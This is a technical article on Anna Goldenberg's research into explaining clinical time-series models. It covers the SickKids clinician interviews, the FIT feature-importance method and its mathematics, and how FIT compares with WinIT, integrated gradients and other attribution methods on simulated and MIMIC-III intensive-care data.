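# Anna Goldenberg's research on explaining time-series models in clinical prediction

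## Clinical predictions over time and what clinicians wanted explained

Anna Goldenberg is a professor of computer science and of laboratory medicine at the University of Toronto, and holds a chair in biomedical informatics and artificial intelligence at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. Her lab develops machine-learning models for health care, focusing on time series, wearable data and early-warning systems. She also co-leads the SickKids service that must, by hospital policy, assess any AI system before staff use it in care or operations.

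An early-warning system updates an estimate of a patient's risk as new measurements arrive. *Prediction of Cardiac Arrest from Physiological Signals in the Pediatric ICU* (Tonekaboni, Mazwi and colleagues, 2018) describes one from Goldenberg's group, a neural network that detects signs of a coming cardiac arrest in monitor signals from a children's intensive care unit (ICU). Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed arrests and false alarms, ranged from 0.61 to 0.83 depending on the signal, with heart rate the most predictive. If the alarm goes off for a child who seemed stable, a risk score alone gives the staff little to act on, and they want to know which measurement changed the score and when.

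A clinical time series is a patient's measurements (vital signs, laboratory results) recorded repeatedly over time. It can be laid out as a table with a row for each feature, such as heart rate, and a column for each time step. An observation is the value of one feature, or of a set of features, at one step. At every step $t$, the model takes the data so far, $X_{0:t}$, and returns the predictive distribution $p(y_t \mid X_{0:t})$, which gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes given those data. A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs an outsider can observe, but whose inner workings are unavailable or don't help explain it.

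Developers often evaluate such models by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC describes performance over many patients, whereas a feature attribution scores how much each input mattered to a single prediction.

Most attribution methods fall into three families. Masking methods hide or replace an input and measure how much the prediction changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Attention methods work on networks that learn weights over their past inputs, and treat a large weight as a sign that the input is important.

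### Why methods for static data fit poorly

Masking and gradient methods were developed on images and other static inputs, whereas data in a hospital record can arrive late or go out of date. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues at Google (2019) pointed out that many people are in hospital because they are already at high risk, so alerts should report and explain increases in risk. A heart rate that has been high all day may contribute a good deal to a high score, but it doesn't explain why the score jumped in the last hour.

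Gradients capture this poorly even when the relevant measurement is recent. If a patient's temperature is 102°F, another tenth of a degree would barely change the predicted risk, so the gradient there is close to zero. But the rise from 98°F, past the fever threshold of 100.4°F, may be what triggered the alarm.

Then there is the way recurrent networks carry the past forward. Hardt and colleagues worked through a simple linear case in which a hidden state $h_t$ summarises the patient's history:

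$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_t \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at time $t$ and $p_t$ is the risk. By the chain rule, the gradient of the risk at a later time $t_1$ with respect to $x_t$ is $h_{t_1}^{\top} A^{t_1-t} B$. The age of the measurement affects the gradient only through the exponent of $A$, so the gradient can grow or shrink exponentially as the gap widens. The method then gives more weight to either very old or very new readings, for reasons unrelated to medicine.

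Masking a value requires putting something in its place. Random noise or a population average may give a reading that this patient could not plausibly have had, and a model's output for an implausible patient is poor evidence about the real one. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, including Goldenberg, repeat this criticism in *What went wrong and when?* (2020), which introduced Feature Importance in Time (FIT), a method for explaining time-series models. They add that attention weights in a recurrent network apply to internal summaries that already blend many earlier measurements, so a large weight cannot be traced directly to one observation.

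How badly do the standard methods do in practice? Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built synthetic data with 50 features and 50 time steps, so that they knew which cells of the table carried the signal. They trained several kinds of network, kept those with accuracy above 95%, and checked whether gradient and masking methods could find the informative cells. Mostly they could not. The methods often picked out the right time step and then marked nearly every feature in it as important. For a clinician that would be like hearing that something happened at three o'clock. Scoring the time steps first, and only then the features within the important ones, improved matters substantially. (These networks gave one label at the end of each series and not a running risk, so the result transfers to hospital alarms only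 by analogy.)

Hardt and colleagues tried a fix on real records from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Instead of using the gradient at the current values, they averaged gradients along a path from the patient's last readings before the period in question to the new ones. One ICU doctor and two medical students judged the top three laboratory or vital-sign results that each method selected for 40 alerts. They accepted 57% of the fixed method's choices as signs of deterioration, compared with 31% for plain gradients, 33% for attention and 24% for random picks.

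These figures measure the medical plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model, because the raters judged whether a result showed the patient getting worse, not whether the model had relied on it. One model raised the alerts and a different one generated the explanations. A plain table of odds ratios, which involves no neural network, reached 52%.

### The SickKids interviews

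Goldenberg's group asked the people who would receive the alarms what they wanted explained. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at SickKids over three weeks, six from the ICU and four from the emergency department. Half had completed residency and the rest were still residents. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and began with what the clinician understood by "explainability".

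The interviewers then asked ICU staff to imagine that a model built into the hospital's record system had warned of a patient's imminent cardiac arrest, which they had not suspected. This scenario used the group's 2018 model. Emergency staff were asked to imagine that a triage model had put a patient who looked generally well into a high-risk category. The interviewers asked how staff would check the alert, what they do now when an existing alarm surprises them, and what they would want to know about the system.

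These clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They did not expect a perfect model, and would accept a weaker one if they could see why it fell short, for instance because it lacked part of the patient's history. One senior clinician assumed that if something was on a computer, somebody had already worked it out. But all of them thought it essential to know what was driving a prediction, because that determined whether they would order tests, go back to the bedside or intervene.

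Clinicians strongly wanted to see feature importance, most of all when the model's prediction differed from their own judgment, because they could then compare the basis for the prediction with their own reasoning. A junior ICU clinician said they could still use a bare number but would give it less weight in a decision than one whose meaning was clear. Clinicians wanted to know which features mattered for the individual patient and which mattered in general. According to the study, patient-level importance is the harder problem, and researchers had explored it far less.

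Uncertainty also counted as a kind of explanation. The interviewees judged a tool by whether its alerts kept matching what they saw in their own patients, and good average accuracy was not enough for them. Some suggested that the system report only predictions with very high confidence scores. This suggestion was a response to alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to tune out alerts after too many false ones.

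Clinicians had more mixed opinions on transparent design, which means using models simple enough to inspect directly, such as decision trees. A senior ICU clinician wanted to see the equation and its weights but conceded that too much detail would not help. A senior emergency clinician said an unexplained conflict between the model and the current protocol would make staff nervous.

Clinicians were least receptive to explanations that show earlier patients who resemble the present one. Such cases might help with a difficult diagnosis, and some interviewees were curious about what colleagues had done in them and how they had turned out, but the idea did not appeal under the time pressure of the ICU or the emergency department. It also depends on a definition of similarity, and clinicians observed that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. The study rejects counterfactual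 explanations, which show what would have to be different for the prediction to change, for a similar reason: they overload clinicians in an ICU, who have almost no time to act. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, since the published interview guide contains no question about counterfactuals.

From the interviews Tonekaboni and colleagues drew three criteria for a good explanation:

- **Representation suited to the task.** Age may be an important feature, but highlighting it is useless if the staff would do the same thing for a patient of any age. An alert about a patient already on the way to surgery may be just as redundant.
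- **Actionability.** An explanation should inform a next step, whether that is looking in on the patient, ordering a test or choosing a treatment. One that deepens understanding of the model without affecting the work counts for less.
- **Consistency.** When the prediction changes, the explanation should change discernibly with it. It should also stay the same across variations in the model's design, and reflect only clinical differences.

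The last requirement, consistency, is harder to meet than it looks, because two models can give the same risk for a patient while relying on different measurements, and accurate explanations of them would then differ. Developers can test consistency on a computer, but they need clinicians at work to test the other two criteria, and progress on those has been slow. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found explanations in 64 studies, but few showed how an explanation would change what a clinician does.

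Ten people at one children's hospital cannot represent clinicians in general. They were a convenience sample, most of them familiar with machine learning and some involved in research on it, and they were reacting to tools not yet in use on their wards. The authors report that the interviews had stopped producing new themes, which is reassuring about this group but is little evidence of what a sceptical nurse elsewhere would think. Some of the questions also encouraged a yes. Few people would probably say no when asked, as the participants were, whether it would be helpful to see the part of a patient's history that had most influenced the model, and whether this might save time.

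Later evidence still favors feature importance. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians real explanations of a working time-series model that predicts deterioration. Feature attributions had stronger positive effects than counterfactuals or if-then rules on trust, understanding, and which features participants thought important. Counterfactuals also helped, which seems to contradict the SickKids finding, but these participants were completing a survey that took 48 minutes on average, with no patient waiting.

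Clinicians may like an explanation without using it well. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested three explanation methods on ten clinicians in Pavia, who preferred SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. The clinicians agreed with the models 86% of the time on average, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

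### The gap in time

Of the explanations clinicians asked for, existing methods were least equipped to provide temporal ones. ICU clinicians wanted to see how a patient's condition had developed, including "the change of state that has resulted in a certain prediction", as Tonekaboni and colleagues put it. The main candidates in 2019, networks called RETAIN and RAIM, relied on attention weights, and Tonekaboni and colleagues cited evidence that such weights can give inconsistent explanations. They also found little work on formally defining temporal explanations. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for health-care AI, repeats the clinicians' request, with the example of a patient whose score on a standard scale of consciousness declines for six hours before a high-risk prediction.

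Three of the four interviewers, Sana Tonekaboni, Shalmali Joshi and Goldenberg, wrote the FIT paper with two others a year later, in 2020. The paper does not cite the interviews, but it addresses the same problem. It supplied the missing definition of importance, under which an observation matters to the extent that it accounts for the change in the model's predictive distribution since the previous time step.

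## How FIT scores a measurement, and what the score misses

To turn that definition into a number, FIT needs a way to measure how far apart two predictions are. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution, $Q$, approximates another, $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, such as death and survival. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Its value depends on which distribution is used as $P$. Suppose a model put a patient's risk of death at 0.10 an hour ago and puts it at 0.60 now. The divergence is 0.751 nats with the current prediction as $P$, but 0.551 with the old one as $P$. Tonekaboni and colleagues use the current prediction as $P$, so that each outcome is weighted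 by the probability the model gives it now.

### Keeping one measurement and hiding the rest

FIT scores an observation $x_{S,t}$, where $S$ is the feature or set of features it covers:

$$I(x_S,t) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big)}_{\text{total shift}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)}_{\text{unexplained shift}}$$

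The total shift is how far the prediction moved in the last step. FIT then makes a partial prediction from all the data up to the previous step and the new values in $S$, treating the other new values as unobserved. The unexplained shift is the gap between this partial prediction and the full one.

In an invented example, a patient's risk rises from 0.10 to 0.60 in an hour as three new readings arrive: a high lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply), a slightly raised heart rate and a normal oxygen saturation. The total shift is 0.751 nats for all three.

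| New reading kept | Risk with only that reading | Unexplained shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.731 |
| Heart rate | 0.12 | 0.650 | 0.100 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.05 | 1.145 | −0.394 |

The scores come from unrounded figures. Lactate explains nearly all of the jump in risk. Heart rate scores close to zero because, on its own, it would have barely changed the risk. The normal oxygen saturation would have lowered the risk to 0.05, further from its final value, so its score is negative.

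The sign of a score doesn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk. The negative score here does belong to a reading that lowered the risk, but a reading that raises it can also score below zero. If an alarming reading alone would have taken the risk from 0.10 to 0.99, and the others brought it back to 0.60, the alarming reading would score −0.424. A positive score can likewise belong to a reading that lowered the risk. If the risk had fallen from 0.60 to 0.10, a reassuring lactate that took it to 0.12 on its own would score 0.549. To see which way a measurement moved the risk, a clinician has to look at the reading and the risk curve as well.

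The formula also has a shorter form, because the terms that involve only the current prediction cancel:

$$I(x_S,t) = \sum_y p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\log\frac{p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})}{p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})}$$

Tonekaboni and colleagues interpret the score as the average number of extra bits that the observation provides towards the full prediction. Lactate's score of 0.731 nats is about 1.05 bits. Since the unexplained shift is never negative, no measurement can score more than the total shift, and a set containing every feature scores exactly that. They also argue that any single feature's score goes to zero as the number of features grows without limit. That is true if the model relies a little on every feature, but if it relies mainly on lactate, adding thousands of other features doesn't change lactate's score.

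It is easy to confuse what FIT hides with what it keeps, partly because Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the definition. The first public version, from March 2020, defined importance as the change in the predictive distribution "had the observation not been seen". That describes occlusion, a masking method that hides $S$. The final version, from October 2020, keeps $S$ and hides the rest. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) still describes FIT as hiding the feature it scores. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) gives each description once. Euranova's independent reimplementation, *muppet.explainers.fit*, follows the final definition.

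The choice matters because the two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose high lactate and high blood acidity arrive together, and either is enough to raise the predicted risk. Hiding lactate barely changes the prediction, because acidity is still there. Occlusion therefore gives each reading almost no credit, while FIT gives both nearly full credit. Now suppose the model raises the risk only when heart rate goes up and blood pressure goes down in the same hour. Hiding either reading keeps the predicted risk from rising, so occlusion credits both. FIT scores both low unless the user scores them as a pair, because neither explains much alone.

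### Filling in the hidden measurements

For the hidden values, FIT averages the model's output over plausible substitutes. With $S^c$ for the features outside $S$ and a hat for a generated value,

$$p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_{S^c,t} \sim p(x_{S^c,t} \mid X_{0:t-1},\, x_{S,t})}\big[\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t}, \hat{x}_{S^c,t})\,\big]$$

The procedure goes like this:

1. Train a generator on patient records to predict the next row of measurements from the earlier ones. This needs no outcome labels.
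2. At each time step, run the model on the data up to the previous step and again on the data up to the current one, and compute the total shift.
3. Draw values for the hidden measurements, given the patient's past and the observed values in $S$.
4. Run the model on each completed row and average the predictions.
5. Compute the unexplained shift from that average and subtract it from the total shift.

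None of these steps requires access to the model's internals, so FIT works on any black box that gives a prediction at every time step. But the code that accompanies the paper, *time series explainability*, requires the training data for the generator as well as a trained model. A hospital that bought a model without its training data would have to fit the generator to its own records.

The generator that Tonekaboni and colleagues chose is a recurrent network with latent variables, which are random internal quantities that let it represent several possible futures. At each step it gives a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve over all the features at once, with a full covariance matrix that records how each pair of features varies together. This matrix lets the kept reading inform the hidden ones. For a kept feature $s$ and a hidden feature $h$ with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$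 and correlation $\rho$, the draws of $h$ have

$$\text{mean} = \mu_h + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}(x_s - \mu_s), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma_h\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose the generator predicts a heart rate of 110 with a standard deviation of 10 and a lactate of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. If the observed lactate is 3.0, the heart rates it draws will centre on 122, with a standard deviation of 8. Random noise or a population average would not reflect this correlation.

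Numerical errors sometimes produce an invalid covariance matrix. Euranova's code then adds a little noise and tries again, by default up to 20 times, before it falls back on the identity matrix. With that matrix the features are uncorrelated, so the kept reading no longer affects the draws.

Goldenberg and her FIT co-author David Duvenaud had already used generated values to explain image classifiers in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018). Their method looks for the part of a picture that a classifier relies on. Earlier methods blurred a region or filled it with grey or noise, which gave the classifier images unlike anything in its training data. Chang and colleagues instead filled the region with plausible content, generated to match the rest of the picture, and averaged over the possibilities. FIT uses the same averaging formula,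 with the patient's past added.

Chang and colleagues also compared two ways to find the region of an image that matters to a classifier. They could look for the smallest region whose removal would most lower the score for the right label, or for the smallest region that would keep the score high when everything else was filled in. They found that removal gave maps with more artifacts, and suspected that it was too easy an optimisation problem, because there are many more ways to push a picture towards any one of 999 wrong labels than towards one particular label. They used the second method for the rest of their experiments. FIT's final definition resembles that method, but FIT doesn't search for a region and needs no gradients from the model, whereas the image method works only on differentiable classifiers.

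### Scoring a group of measurements

Because $S$ can be any set of features, FIT can score several measurements jointly, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Tonekaboni and colleagues give a clinical example in which uncorrelated changes in these two may signal instability. They suggest scoring a standard panel of blood tests as one unit, or looking for the smallest set of new measurements that would closely reproduce the full prediction.

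The user has to choose which sets of features to score. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Tonekaboni and colleagues, called this a main limitation, because a user without prior knowledge would have to try every subset. The paper's mortality model uses 28 vital signs and laboratory measurements, which form 378 pairs and more than 268 million sets of any size. Tonekaboni and colleagues replied that FIT could be combined with existing search methods, such as greedy search, and they tried grouping features by correlation. A search would also need some penalty for size, because the set of all features always gets the maximum score.

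### Delayed effects and slow decline

FIT compares each prediction only with the one immediately before it. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper pointed out that this can give one event all the credit when the model needed two. If a model reacts only when the same event occurs in two successive hours, its prediction doesn't move after the first event, so the total shift is zero and that event can't get a positive score. The prediction jumps after the second event, but by then the first is part of the known past in both terms of the formula, so only the second gets credit.

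The reviewer's practical concern was drugs, many of which have negligible immediate effects but substantial later ones. The paper's mortality model partly avoids this problem by predicting death over the next 48 hours, which allows time for delayed effects, but the reviewer noted that this isn't a general solution. The chair who recommended accepting Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper also asked them to address this.

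In response, Tonekaboni and colleagues defended immediate attribution as useful for real-time prediction, where staff want to know what the newest observation added. They also sketched a way to extend the method to delayed effects, by measuring the shift over a longer interval with a generator that produces several time steps at once. The reviewer considered these suggestions sound but "fairly limited and ad-hoc", and raised the paper's score. Tonekaboni and colleagues left the extension for later work, and Leung and colleagues developed a method along these lines, called WinIT.

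*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* provides some direct evidence of the problem. It reports that FIT gave a score of zero to the earlier of two inputs, although the small forecasting formula being explained used both. This is a weak test of FIT, however, because the example had a single feature, so FIT had no others to hide, and the earlier input had no previous prediction to compare with.

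FIT also gives low scores during gradual deterioration, even when each reading affects the prediction immediately. If the risk climbs from 0.10 to 0.60 in a single hour, the total shift to explain is 0.751 nats. If it climbs to the same level by 0.05 an hour for ten hours, the hourly total shifts add up to only about 0.07 nats, because small steps produce disproportionately small divergences. A chart of FIT scores would look almost blank. If the risk stays at 0.90 all day, there is no shift to explain. FIT is therefore better suited to explaining an alert about a sudden rise, which is what Hardt and colleagues wanted to explain, than to showing a doctor why a patient has been in danger since morning.

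### Credit for measurements the model ignores

A measurement that the model ignores can still get a nonzero score, even if it carries no information about the other measurements. The total shift starts from the model's actual earlier prediction, whereas the unexplained shift starts from its average prediction over generated current values. The score of such a measurement is guaranteed to be zero only when the two starting points agree.

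The earlier prediction and the average prediction over plausible new rows may well differ. For example, a model might raise the risk slightly with every hour in intensive care, whatever the readings. In the example above, the earlier prediction would still be 0.10, but the average over plausible new rows might be 0.13. The ignored measurement would then score 0.144, and so would every other ignored measurement in the same hour. This could be one reason Leung and colleagues saw FIT mark many features at the same time step as important in intensive-care records.

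Correlation can also produce a positive score for a measurement the model ignores. Suppose the model uses lactate but not heart rate, and the two tend to rise together. When FIT keeps a high heart rate and hides lactate, the generator draws higher lactate values, the predicted risk goes up, and heart rate gets a positive score. That score is wrong for an engineer trying to find out which inputs the model uses, though a clinician might not mind it, since the heart rate was informative about the patient.

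All of this assumes that the generator is accurate, and a Gaussian is a poor fit for some hospital data. Ventilator use, for example, is coded as 1 or 0, but a Gaussian will produce values like 0.4 or −0.2 that the model never saw in training. A reviewer of Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper raised this problem and the difficulty of estimating a full covariance matrix for many features. The matrix has 406 distinct entries for 28 features and about half a million for 1,000. The researchers replied that simpler approximations of the matrix would help with large numbers of features. They also said that FIT could use other kinds of generator for binary data, which the scoring formula allows.

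Even with a better generator, the score wouldn't show what is making the patient ill. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to very sick people, so a model may learn to treat such a drug as a sign of danger. If the predicted risk jumps when a nurse starts the drug, FIT would be right to give the drug a high score, even though stopping it could kill the patient.

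## How FIT did on simulated and intensive-care data

Checking an explanation requires knowing which observations the model used. Nobody knows this for hospital records, so Tonekaboni and colleagues started with simulated data, for which they had written the rule.

### Simulations with a known answer

The easiest dataset, Spike, has three features that run for 80 time steps, with spikes at random moments. The outcome switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular feature and stays at 1. Spikes in the other two features have no effect. The network learned this rule almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, so the right explanation is a single observation out of 240.

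AUROC is too lenient a score for finding one observation among so many. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is stricter. It uses a list of observations ranked from the highest importance score to the lowest. At each point in the list, precision is the share of observations so far that are truly important, and recall is the share of all the important observations found so far. AUPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall, and 1 is perfect. In an example Leung and colleagues give for this dataset, the one right observation comes fourth on the list, and the AUROC is still 0.987 but the AUPRC is only 0.125.

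FIT had an AUPRC of 0.866 on Spike, lower than the 0.932 of augmented feature occlusion, a simpler masking method. The masking method replaces each value with one drawn from the same feature elsewhere in the data and measures how much the prediction changes. FIT's generator brought no advantage on a problem this easy. Gradient methods scored only 0.52 to 0.67 because they also marked later spikes in the relevant feature, after the outcome had already switched.

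The State data are harder. A hidden process moves between two states, and the outcome depends on one feature in the first state and on a different feature in the second. FIT had the highest AUPRC, at 0.171. Integrated gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline (usually all zeros) to the real data, came next at 0.041. Several other methods scored about 0.025, which is roughly what guessing would get, since their AUROC was near 0.5. FIT did far better than guessing, but most of the observations it ranked near the top were still wrong. On a third dataset, Switch-Feature, which has three states and smoother signals, FIT scored 0.159 and the next-best method scored 0.048.

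Part of this lead comes from the answer key, which marks the driving feature only when the state changes. This favors FIT, which by definition scores changes. But the outcome depends on that feature at every step. Gradient and attention methods often found the right feature and kept marking it for as long as the state lasted, and those later marks all count as errors.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, retested FIT on State data and found nearly the opposite ranking of methods. Precision, averaged over all cut-offs, was 0.483 for FIT and 0.926 for Deep-Lift, which passes the prediction back through the network's layers to the inputs. Deep-Lift could hardly have done so well if only the switching moments counted as correct, so Jang and colleagues probably marked the driving feature throughout each state. FIT still had the highest recall of the methods they compared.

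FIT's success on the harder data also depends on its generator. When Tonekaboni and colleagues filled in hidden values by carrying the last reading forward, the AUROC of FIT's explanations fell from 0.72 to 0.53, close to guessing, and filling in the average gave 0.48. The scoring formula was the same each time, so a hospital should expect poor explanations from FIT if its generator is bad at filling in hidden values.

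### Intensive-care records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on real patient data from 22,988 adult admissions in MIMIC-III, using 48 hours of data from each, averaged into hourly blocks. They used FIT to explain two models. The mortality model updates the risk of death within 48 hours and had an AUROC of 0.79. The other model predicted whether a patient would be on a ventilator or on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

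The correct explanations for the intensive-care data aren't known, so the researchers used a deterioration test. They masked the observations that a method ranked highest and measured how much the model's AUROC fell. The fall should be large if the method has found what the model relies on. Removing one heart-rate reading has little effect when the next is almost the same, so they carried the previous value forward instead.

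The test had two forms. The top-5% form pooled the scores for all patients and masked the highest 5%, so some patients could lose many observations and others none. The top-50 form masked each patient's 50 highest-scoring observations, out of roughly 1,300. It included only patients whose predicted risk of death had changed by more than 0.85 during the stay or, for the second model, whose average predicted likelihood of an intervention was above 0.25.

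| Fall in AUROC (higher is better) | Mortality, top 5% | Mortality, top 50 | Interventions, top 5% | Interventions, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| Deep-Lift | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| GradSHAP | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.028 | 0.064 |

Feature occlusion replaces each value with random noise. GradSHAP is another gradient method, and LIME fits a simple linear model around each prediction.

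FIT's best result is the fall of 0.133 for mortality. Its margin over feature occlusion is uncertain because the reported error ranges (±0.025 and ±0.042) overlap. The patients also suited FIT, since a risk that changes by 0.85 gives it a large shift to explain. FIT and Deep-Lift tied on the top-5% test, as a NeurIPS reviewer of Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper pointed out.

For interventions, FIT was not ahead, and it came sixth of the seven methods compared on the top-50 test. The paper's abstract calls the approach "superior in identifying important time points and observations", which is fair for the harder simulations and for mortality, but not for interventions.

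Tonekaboni and colleagues also tested FIT's ability to score several measurements together. They sorted the features into five correlated groups, and the resulting drops in AUROC ranged from 0.004 to 0.011. The largest drop, 0.011 ± 0.015, came from a group of 12 features, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether group scores are useful.

FIT took 353 seconds to explain a batch of 200 intensive-care patients, compared with 126 for integrated gradients and 5 for Deep-Lift. That is still under two seconds per patient for all 48 hours, which is fast enough for a model that updates hourly.

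Finally, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether FIT's explanations depend on the model. They gradually replaced the mortality model's trained weights with random numbers and compared the new explanations with the old. If the rankings had stayed the same, the explanations would have reflected the patients' data rather than the model. The rankings diverged, so FIT passed. This is a minimal requirement, but some popular methods for explaining image classifiers have failed to meet it.

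Two reviewers of Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper suggested having clinicians look at the explanations. Another considered the deterioration test "of limited utility in practice" and wanted to see the scores plotted over patients' records, with comments on whether they made medical sense. The published paper includes no evaluation by clinicians. This is surprising because three of its authors had recently interviewed clinicians about explanations and concluded that a good one should inform the next step in care. You can't tell from a fall in AUROC whether FIT's explanations do that. Even a panel as small as Hardt and colleagues', with one doctor and two medical students, would have provided some evidence.

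### Late effects and the choice of masking rule

WinIT, the successor to FIT from Leung and colleagues, deals with the delayed effects that FIT misses. It starts from the quantity $i(S)_a^b$, the change in the prediction at time $b$ when a generator replaces feature $S$ at every step from $a$ to $b$. The importance of the single observation at time $a$ for the later prediction at $b$ is then a difference:

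$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Suppose lactate jumps at three o'clock and the model raises the patient's risk at five. Hiding lactate from three to five removes the jump, so the risk at five changes a lot. Hiding it only from four to five leaves the jump visible, so the risk barely changes. The difference between these two changes is large, so WinIT gives the three o'clock reading a high importance score. For the two o'clock reading, WinIT compares hiding lactate from two to five with hiding it from three to five. Both intervals contain the jump, so the difference is close to zero. WinIT averages these differences over a window of later predictions, ten steps long in the main experiments.

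WinIT hides the feature it scores and keeps the others, the reverse of FIT. Like occlusion, it therefore underrates readings that duplicate each other.

To test delayed effects, Leung and colleagues altered the Spike data so that the outcome switched two steps after the spike. FIT's AUPRC fell from 0.803 to 0.002. On average, FIT ranked the right observation 168th out of 240, worse than the roughly 120th expected from a random ranking. WinIT's AUPRC fell only from 1.0 to 0.996. The two occlusion methods also dropped sharply, but Deep-Lift hardly changed (0.887 to 0.883).

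Leung and colleagues then repeated the mortality experiment on MIMIC-III with their own model. Masking the top 50 observations reduced AUROC by 0.099 with WinIT, 0.082 with Dynamask and 0.073 with FIT. Dynamask, a 2021 method by Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar, uses a nearly binary mask to learn which cells of the table to hide. FIT still did much better than the gradient methods, which all reduced AUROC by about 0.02. FIT's reduction was much smaller than the 0.133 in the original paper, possibly because Leung and colleagues didn't limit the test to patients with large swings in risk.

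Their most important finding for FIT's record is that the original masking rule favours methods that flag early hours. The rule carries the previous value forward to the end of the record, so flagging a heart rate at hour 2 overwrites 47 hourly values, while flagging one at hour 47 overwrites two. A method that favours early hours therefore removes more data, which makes the observations it flags appear more important. Gradient methods tend to favour recent hours, so the test puts them at a disadvantage.

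Leung and colleagues tried two other masking rules. One stops masking when the feature has moved by more than one standard deviation from the first masked value. The other does the same but also fixes the total number of masked values, so that every method removes about the same amount of data. WinIT ranked first under all three rules, but the gradient methods' ranking relative to FIT and occlusion changed. Some of FIT's lead over Deep-Lift and integrated gradients in 2020 may therefore have come from the masking rule. Its lead over feature occlusion is harder to explain this way, because occlusion tends to flag early hours too.

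Results on simulated data can be just as sensitive to how they are scored. Dynamask gives many observations the same score, and its AUPRC on State data was either 0.278, the best of any method, or 0.038, depending on how the calculation filled the gaps between ties. FIT's AUPRC changed only from 0.230 to 0.194.

### Comparisons since 2025

More recent tests have reversed the ranking of FIT and integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues compared 14 methods on mortality prediction. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods on explaining why a prediction had changed from one hour to the next. Each row of the table uses MIMIC-III and the 50 highest-ranked observations. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

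| Study | Measure | FIT | Integrated gradients | WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | Fall in AUROC | 0.133 | 0.056 | – |
| Leung and colleagues | Fall in AUROC | 0.073 | 0.020 | 0.099 |
| Jang and colleagues | Cumulative change in prediction | 0.015 | 0.342 | 0.020 |
| Kim and colleagues | Cumulative change in the hourly difference | 0.0034 | 0.0134 | 0.0196 |

In every row, the best score of all belonged to the method that the study was introducing.

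Jang and colleagues changed the measure because masking many observations at once lets opposite effects cancel. If a fast heart rate adds 0.2 to the risk and a good oxygen reading subtracts 0.2, removing both leaves the prediction where it was, and a method that correctly picked out both gets no credit. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes the top $K$ observations one at a time and adds up the changes:

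$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \rVert_1$$

Here $F$ gives the model's outcome probabilities and $x_k$ is the patient's record after $k$ removals.

There is good evidence that cancellation matters. Masking the 10% of observations with the largest integrated-gradients scores, regardless of sign, left 97.4% of the model's classifications unchanged. When the observations that pushed the prediction in one direction were masked first, only 85.5% stayed the same. The attribution method was the same in both cases, but the older kind of test gave it a better score for ignoring half of what mattered. Integrated gradients did well on CPD, and TIMING, a version that leaves random stretches of the record intact while it computes the gradients, did slightly better (0.366).

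Cancellation doesn't fully account for FIT's low score, since masking FIT's top 20% all at once also left 99.1% of classifications unchanged. FIT may also have done poorly partly because Jang and colleagues explained a single classification of the whole record, while FIT's score for hour 5 describes how the prediction changed at that hour, and later readings may have made that change irrelevant.

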